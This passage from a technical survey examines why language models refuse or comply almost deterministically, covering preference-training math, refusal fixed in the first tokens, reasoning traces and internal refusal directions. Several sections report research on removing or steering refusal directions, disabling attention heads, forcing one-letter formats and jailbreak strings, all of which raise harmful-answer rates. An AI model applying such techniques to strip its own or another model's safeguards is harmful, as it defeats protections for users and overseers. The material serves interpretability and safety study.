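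Dierking and colleagues came close to this test, but they did not run supervised fine-tuning on mixed labels, and they simulated disagreement by reversing the label on some questions rather than collecting several opinions on each. A proper test would use borderline requests with a known split among many raters, train one copy of a model with supervised fine-tuning and another with preference training, and sample each copy hundreds of times per request. Both explanations could be partly right. Supervised examples may settle most verdicts, and preference training may make the model more consistent on those that remain uncertain.

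### Refusals before safety training

In both explanations, training can start from a model that already refuses some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and the chat models built from them on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

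These base models may have learned to refuse from text written by chatbots. Two of the three, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, came out after ChatGPT, and their developers have not fully described the training data. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were shorter and blunter than its chat version's. A test of the older research model Pythia 12B, reported in a discussion below the article, found a refusal rate of 13%. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt began by describing a conversation with a helpful, polite assistant, although some of these refusals were only statements that the model was unable to help.

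A base model's verdict can therefore depend heavily on how the prompt frames the conversation. Kissane and colleagues used greedy decoding and a list of refusal phrases, so their percentages are shares of prompts refused and don't show how consistently a base model refuses a given prompt. Testing whether later training made verdicts more certain would require sampling the base model repeatedly on the same prompts. The log-odds z_ref in the two-reply formula are also usually measured after supervised fine-tuning, by which point most of the movement towards refusal may already have happened.

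### Where models lose variety

Researchers have measured the variety of models' replies much more often in ordinary writing and problem-solving than in refusals. They call a severe loss of variety mode collapse, where a model's output concentrates on a few of many possible replies. Karouzos and colleagues tracked variety across 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of training. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

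| Training line | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left, as a share of the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the diversity of replies the most, and the size of the reduction depended on the training data. The Think model, which learned from the reasoning of just two other models, lost more diversity at this stage than the Instruct model, which learned from a broader mixture. DPO then reduced diversity more in the Instruct model, which had more left. An entropy-based count of effectively distinct replies fell from about 3.4 per prompt in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models.

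RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This is compatible with the amplification argument because when a program only marks answers right or wrong, all correct answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum then keeps the ratios between equally rewarded replies the same as in the starting model. Preference models rank every reply against every other, so ties are much less likely.

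Trained models also differ in how concentrated their next-token probabilities are. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write long lists of numbers drawn from a stated distribution. In one test, no number was supposed to appear more than 20% of the time. Four models, including Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-v3, generally gave their top choice at each step a probability above 0.9, while the other four, including GPT-4o, spread their probability more widely. The first group's finished lists matched the requested proportions about as well as the second group's because the favoured number changed from one step to the next, so near-certainty about each token need not make the whole output uniform.

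### Collapse of wording and collapse of the verdict

None of these measurements shows how certain a model is about refusing. If V is the verdict and Y the full reply, the entropy of the replies splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(V) + H(Y | V).

H(V) is the uncertainty about whether the model refuses or complies, and H(Y | V) is the uncertainty about its wording that remains once we know which it does. With only two outcomes, H(V) can't exceed one bit, and it is 0.14 bits for a model that refuses 98% of the time. The wording of a hundred-word reply can easily add dozens of bits. A model could therefore lose most of its variety in wording and still refuse half the time. Whether it refuses could also become almost fully predictable while a general measure of diversity hardly changes.

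Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in wording and variety in meaning did not change together. On creative writing, the Think model varied its word sequences much more than the base model did (0.80 against 0.23 on their scale), but variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On questions about contested values, its replies became 78% less varied in meaning by the embedding measure, but pairs of replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. They could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or confusion. The Instruct model's replies to the same questions mostly stopped contradicting each other.

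Preference training can also narrow a model's wording for reasons unrelated to harm. Skobelev and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer replies that a base model already finds likely, even when the replies are equally correct. If this preference adds c log π_ref(y) to the reward, then ignoring other rewards, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β). With c and β both at 0.1, a phrase that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With β at 0.01 instead, it becomes about 2,000 times as likely. This could explain why refusals settle into stock phrases. It would affect whether the model refuses only if raters also found refusing more typical than complying, or the reverse.

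### Training methods that keep more of the spread

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes collapse or prevents it. Slocum and colleagues attribute collapse to the penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) does too, and shows that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every reply the starting model could give. Both positions follow from the same formula. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. A small penalty keeps the other reply's probability above zero, but if that probability is 0.0001%, someone who asks a hundred times is still very unlikely to see it.

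The penalty does two jobs. It rewards entropy, and it keeps the model close to its starting point. Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method called soft preference learning, which gives entropy its own weight α and leaves β to control closeness to the starting model. The two-reply formula becomes

z = (β/α) z_ref + Δ/α.

Standard training is the case where α equals β. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one of them. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the probability of the preferred reply from 99.9999% to 99.9%. An α of 0.5 gives 94%, and an α of 1 gives 80%, which matches the raters. In tests on Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied replies than DPO at a higher sampling temperature, for the same quality. It also gave better-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions. Intermediate values of α worked best, and quality fell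 when α was too high. Slocum and colleagues didn't test refusals.

Xiao and colleagues add an entropy term designed to reproduce the raters' split exactly. On Llama-2-7B, the term cut the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. They also proved that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove the bias. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for such replacements to preserve variety when training on checkable tasks, which is a more modest goal than matching raters.

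Other methods change the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each outcome by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good replies that the starting model rarely gives, so that all sufficiently good replies become equally likely. If refusing and answering a borderline request were both good enough, a model trained with the second method would do each about half the time, regardless of which one most raters preferred.

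Developers may not want a model's refusal rate to match the share of raters who favor refusal. If 80% of raters think a request is too dangerous to answer, a model that answers it 20% of the time satisfies neither side. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that exaggerating the majority preference can help by filtering out rating errors. A more selective method would keep the model's behavior on dangerous requests and change it only on requests where reasonable people disagree.

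Dierking and colleagues propose a method in which the developer chooses how often each viewpoint should appear on certain prompts, and training penalises departures from that target. In theory, this changes the balance between viewpoints without changing the relative probabilities of replies within each one. If the two viewpoints were refusing and complying, the method would directly change how often the model refuses. But estimating the balance for every prompt takes many samples, so the practical version pools replies across all the relevant prompts. A model that always refused half of those prompts and always answered the other half would meet a 50% target exactly, even though its decision on each prompt was as deterministic as before.

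## Decisions fixed in the first words

Preference training rewards whole replies, but a model writes one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow. A model that could either refuse or comply before its first word can therefore be almost certain to do one or the other a few words later. If an opening apology or agreement largely determines the rest of the reply, training can make refusal or compliance nearly certain by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens.

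### How an opening settles the rest

Suppose a model starts 60% of its replies to a prompt with an apology and the other 40% with an agreement. It refuses 99% of the time after an apology and complies 98% of the time after an agreement. Before the reply starts, the probability of compliance is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.40, which is a log-odds of −0.4. The log-odds become −4.6 after an apology or +3.9 after an agreement.

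*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that a few "forking tokens" can each redirect all the text after them, while most of the alternatives a model is likely to sample change only the wording. A near-deterministic decision to refuse needs both an early token that settles it and later tokens that rarely reverse it. If every token of a 300-token refusal had a 1% chance of turning the reply towards compliance, only about 5% of such replies would remain refusals to the end. For 99% to do so, the chance per token could be no more than about 1 in 30,000.

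When a model's first words largely determine whether it refuses, training can make it more consistent by changing only how it opens. The early decision isn't enough by itself, since the model in the example still complies 40% of the time. But if training raises the share of replies that open with an apology from 60% to 99.5%, the refusal rate rises to 98.5%, even though the model continues each opening as before. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect when an apology is already the likelier opening.

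In real models, the first word of a reply is closely tied to whether the model refuses. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, collected about 37,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model refused 10% of the time, and 99.5% of the refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the other replies. It follows that 87% of the replies beginning with "I" were refusals, compared with about 1 in 1,700 of the rest. The link may be somewhat weaker, because the researchers detected refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and could have missed refusals that opened differently.

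### Safety training in the first few tokens

A correlation like this can't show whether the opening words cause the model to refuse or comply, or only reflect a decision it has already made. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues had the two base models, which had no safety training, continue from a refusal opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. "I apologize" alone worked much less well than "I apologize, but I cannot", presumably because an apology can still lead into an answer.

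The base models had therefore learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training could make a model look safe just by making a refusal's opening words more likely, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. They measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions at each token of harmful answers to the same instructions. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

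The formula for the optimum of preference training predicts this pattern. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the model refuses. Training then leaves the relative odds of any two refusals unchanged, because they earn the same reward. Once the opening words determine whether the reply is a refusal, every continuation earns the same reward, so the trained model should predict the next token exactly as the starting model did. The KL penalty is smallest if training changes whether the model refuses by changing the tokens that decide it.

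Qi and colleagues give a more practical reason. People who write training examples don't write responses that start to provide harmful help and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a compliant opening, so it gets almost no training on how to continue after one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the training signal is strongest at the start of a response. It points to a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 10% gets a push of 0.9 and one at 99% gets 0.01. If the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal from its opening, most of the learning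 has to happen in the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that later tokens are nearly certain.

That assumption is too strong for real text. Across 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, the base models' average probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of reply, but levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the push on a token is still half its maximum, and the proof's bound is vacuous. The measurements therefore support the argument's direction more than its strength. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason, that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a training signal from many of them, while late tokens affect little besides their own predictions.

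Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, separated the effect of training from the effect of generating text. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. It was usually two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models, and at the start of a reply the difference could be as large as 1.2 versus 12. If there are only two possible tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 means their probabilities are about 95.5% and 4.5%.

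The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply went on, in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced part of the preceding text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. A model's own words therefore narrow what it is likely to write next, whether or not it has been aligned, and alignment narrows the range it starts from. None of the tasks was about refusal, and the branching factor reflects variety in wording as well as in whether the model refuses or complies.

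Safety training can affect more than the opening words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and a staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment and a decision before it replies. The training changed the model's predictions mostly during the assessment and near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so this method moves the point where the model commits to refusing or complying but doesn't remove it.

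Even models with ordinary training retain information that a reply is harmful while they write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various depths in a reply. The network's activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply got longer, while activations at ordinary words separated them much less. The model may therefore continue a harmful reply because it rarely uses this information, rather than because it lacks it.

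### A mixture of firm verdicts

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the trace, before it answers, so its decision to refuse or comply can change at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four open models on 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The others were Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

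For each prompt, the researchers sampled five traces at a temperature of 0.6, then five answers from each trace. A judge that saw only the prompt and the answer scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and for each trace, then averaged each measure over the whole set.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
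|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace made the answers more alike in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B it removed nearly all of the variation, though there was little to begin with.

A mixed verdict on a prompt can therefore be a mixture of nearly certain verdicts on its traces. Imagine that 40% of a model's traces for some prompt lead to compliance 99% of the time, and the other 60% lead to compliance 1% of the time. The compliance probability for the prompt is again about 0.40. The variance of a score that is always 0 or 1 splits into two parts:

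total variance = average variance within a trace + variance between the averages of the traces.

Here the total variance of 0.240 is the sum of 0.010 within traces and 0.230 between them. The standard deviation is 0.49 for the prompt but only 0.10 for a single trace. If every trace had instead left the model with a 40% chance of complying, the variance between traces would be zero, and fixing the trace would not reduce the total. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell these two models apart.

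Some of the drop in the table probably comes from measuring the standard deviation over fewer answers. If a prompt gets full compliance 10% of the time regardless of the trace, the expected standard deviation is about 0.28 over 25 answers but 0.17 over five, because a group of five often contains no compliant answer. That 38% fall matches Qwen3-8B's. This effect can't produce a fall of more than about 60%, so it doesn't explain the 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B, but it could account for much of the halving in the distilled models.

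The clearest evidence comes from six prompts on which the verdict varied a lot, three each for the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers sampled ten answers from each of five traces per prompt. In all 30 traces, the average score was either 0.00 or at least 0.95, and every prompt had traces of both kinds. If the trace had made no difference, ten matching answers would have been rare. Because the researchers chose these prompts for their high variance, the results show that a prompt's verdict can vary between traces while staying nearly constant within each one, but not how often this happens.

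The researchers restarted generation from successive points in the trace and tracked how the scores changed, to find where the verdict formed. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often, but not always, determined the verdict, and first sentences with similar meanings could lead to opposite outcomes. In a set of results for five prompts, 11 of the model's 23 opening sentences gave an average score within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and most of the rest left both outcomes reasonably likely. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards its verdict more gradually.

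The same opening sentences had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model. Both distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and may have picked up the pattern there. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* suggests that a model trained to imitate reasoning may reproduce its form without all of its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large as the distilled Llama model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

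The researchers also tried removing a refusal direction, which is a direction in the network's activations whose strength makes refusal more or less likely. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, removal raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on which tokens supplied the direction. The technique worked less reliably than it does on chat models that don't write traces. It also did more damage, typically lowering results on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In GPT-OSS-20B, one version left about 40% of the traces unfinished.

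### Whether the trace makes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that whether a model will refuse or comply is largely predictable when its reasoning trace begins. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the trace in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The text of that token barely predicted the outcome. The signal in the activations was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

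Turning off the reasoning trace also left most verdicts unchanged. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The more common verdict was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. The changes that did occur did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts.

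The wording of a trace can suggest more deliberation than there is. In between 15% and 34% of the traces, the sentences switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. To test whether a switch affected the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, and between 71% and 92% had no significant effect. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the sentences suggested.

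These results may be compatible with the gradual movement in GPT-OSS-20B, because the two studies looked at different things. At the first token, the activations contain little except the prompt, so a classifier trained on them learns which prompts draw refusals. It can't distinguish two traces of the same prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* compared such traces, using prompts selected for their mixed verdicts. The verdict may be nearly settled before the trace starts for most prompts and depend on the trace for a minority.

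Ri and colleagues also report that the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the trace. Answers sampled from that point averaged below 0.2 on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 95-to-5 split scores 0.19. Comparing this score with that of answers sampled before the trace would be more useful than their comparison with a coin flip, because the score would be low at every point if most prompts get the same outcome regardless of the trace.

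In some models, the decision to refuse or comply seems to change late in the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a "refusal score", a classifier's estimate of the probability of refusal, through several models' reasoning traces. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose, stayed high for most of the trace and then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the high score in the middle may partly reflect the harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. The drop itself appears to affect the answer, because switching off about 3% of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought the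 rate of harmful answers below 10%.

*Beyond a Single Direction* measured how much the decision to refuse or comply depends on the written trace and how much on the activations. On 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model had refused, it steered the activations away from refusal by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to them as the model ran.

| Activations | Trace | Requests answered |
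|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With the original trace in place, many answers remained refusals even when steering pushed toward compliance, and rewriting the trace changed about half of the verdicts without steering. So the text of the trace influences the verdict rather than just describing a decision the network has already made. These results come from one distilled model. It was run with greedy decoding, so the percentages don't show how far the probability of compliance moved on each request.

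A similar mixture appears outside refusal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. Steering the model changed its choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and its new reasoning often justified the new choice.

### Gradual refusals and abrupt letters

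If a model writes no reasoning trace, any decision it makes before the first word must happen in its layers. Each layer revises the activations, and the last one produces the token scores. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method that estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which told the model to reply with a single letter.

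| Change across the layers | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusal's first word rises (open-ended) | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |
| Probability of the correct letter rises (multiple choice) | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |

In the open-ended form, the probability of a refusal's first word rose slowly across the layers, and it rose much more on questions that Llama usually refused than on those it never refused. In the multiple-choice form, the answer letter emerged within about four layers, at the same depth for both groups, and the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. The models almost never refused in this form, even on questions they mostly refused in the open-ended form.

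The instruction mattered more than the list of options. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal word still had a probability of about 0.5 when the options appeared without the instruction, and about 0.05 with it. This helps explain the effect of answer formats that Chen and colleagues observed across 14 models. A one-letter reply cannot open with an apology, which is how a refusal would normally begin.

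Epifantsev and colleagues also argue that choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling other heads in the same layers had almost no effect. But 0.05 is far below the refusal word's probability in the open-ended form, and refusal did not return in Qwen, so competition from these heads explains at most part of the effect.

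The slow build-up suggests that a near-certain refusal doesn't need a sudden switch at one layer. Evidence for refusing can accumulate over 15 or more layers, and softmax and the choice of the first word then turn the total into a definite opening. But the curves are averages over many questions, so some refusals could still form abruptly at different depths. An abrupt change across layers also doesn't imply a sharp boundary between requests. The letters appeared just as suddenly on questions that Llama never refused as on those it usually refused, and only the gradual curve differed between the two groups.

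## The refusal direction inside the model

Researchers can detect a refusal partway through the network and reverse it by changing the activations there, as expected if the refusal builds up over many layers before the first word. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations has much of the control over refusal. This suggests another explanation for near-deterministic refusal or compliance: the model switches when the signal along that direction crosses a threshold. But a single direction can also control refusal gradually. How sharp the switch is depends on how strongly the model responds to the signal and where ordinary prompts fall along it.

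### Finding the direction and testing it

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the strength of that direction in the activations.

In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the average activations are (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0), so the direction that separates the groups lies along the first number. Removing this direction from a prompt's activations sets the first number to zero, and adding the difference raises it by 4.

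In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this idea to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer for each token between the instruction and the reply, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

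The first test removed the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The second test added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and they refused many that they normally followed. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

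Arditi and colleagues also tested a permanent form of removal, mathematically equivalent to the first, on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The results give a better idea of the size of the effect.

| Model | Harmful answers, unmodified | Direction removed, usual system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
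| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

These tests are evidence that the direction causes refusals. Removing it left most other abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But even without the direction, the Llama 2 models rarely gave harmful answers while their usual system prompt was in place, so something other than the direction can keep a model from complying.

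Arditi and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt could affect the same direction. In Qwen 1.8B, a string that made the model comply with harmful requests lowered the direction's strength almost to its level on harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it high. The test covered only one string in one model, but it suggests that wording can change the same internal variable that researchers change by steering.

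None of these tests measures how steeply refusal changes with the strength of the refusal direction. They compare the unmodified model with one large intervention and use greedy decoding, so each prompt gives a single result, refusal or compliance, at each setting. Either a gradual or an abrupt change could produce these results.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, since harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in both respects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these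 positions because models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens.

The model's mistakes, in which it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, help show whether its activations reflect a request's harmfulness or the model's decision. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests resembled accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped requests by whether the model accepted them, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones.

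Each position gives its own direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer.

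| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness signal changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (signal raised) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (signal lowered) | No |

Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No", even for the bomb. If the direction meant "this is harmful", adding it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". A reader of the authors' summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The authors agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words that carry the meaning of refusal. That fits the evidence that whether a model refuses or complies depends heavily on its opening words.

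Some jailbreaks seem to exploit the separation between the two signals. Zhao and colleagues found that certain prompts suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. On persuasion jailbreaks, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the two signals together, so that a high harmfulness signal makes refusal more likely.

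With two signals, the boundary's overall steepness is the product of three rates: how fast the harmfulness signal changes with the request, how fast the refusal signal changes with the harmfulness signal, and how fast the log-odds of refusing change with the refusal signal. A large value for any of them could make the boundary steep. Steering along the refusal direction measures only the last of these rates, so a model could respond gradually to steering and still have a steep boundary between requests.

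### Many directions that control refusal

Subtracting averages yields one direction per layer and token position, but other directions may work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for directions that raise refusal when added and that, when removed, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

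Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and removed each in turn. In the Qwen models, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimensions increased, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since each token has 5,120 activations in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

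Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Later layers recombine the activations, so removing one direction could weaken another there. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, although each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the direction found by subtracting averages.

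This is good evidence that refusal has more than one internal cause. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same example replies, which they had produced by steering along the direction found by subtracting averages. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one trade-off

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as lacking a needed ability, having too little information, or being asked a question that treats them as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including these, several safety categories, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

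Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign. At the strengths used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group with every direction. Any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so results at lower strengths are more informative.

| Direction taken from | Benign requests refused at strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
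|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At strength 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of benign ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person reached a similar balance between refusal and overrefusal, 100% and 66%, only at strength 60. Between strengths 10 and 30, the log-odds of refusing a benign request rose by about 1.9 with the crime direction and by about 0.7 with the other.

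The directions differ more in the kind of refusal they produce. In every case tested, steering Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person made it refuse by citing its nature or abilities, while steering it along the professional-advice direction made it refuse on safety or ethical grounds. To explain the directions' common effect, the researchers broke Gemma's activations into 16,384 simpler features at each of three layers and ranked the features by how well they distinguished refused harmful requests from answered benign ones. Nearly 900 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal.

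Removing directions produced less unified results. The researchers pooled harmful requests of all 11 kinds that a model had refused. Removing any single kind's direction reversed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals and 39.1% of Llama 3 8B's, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1% and 69.5%. About two thirds of the pool were safety refusals, yet removing the main safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own finding, in a separate test, that removing this direction suppressed safety refusals, or with the large effects that Arditi and colleagues found. The outcome may depend heavily on which prompts define the direction.

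So "one direction" is a reasonable summary of what happens when researchers push a model towards refusing, but a poorer description of everything inside the model that can lead to a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that the written trace makes the explanation more complicated still in reasoning models.

### Why steering produces an S-curve

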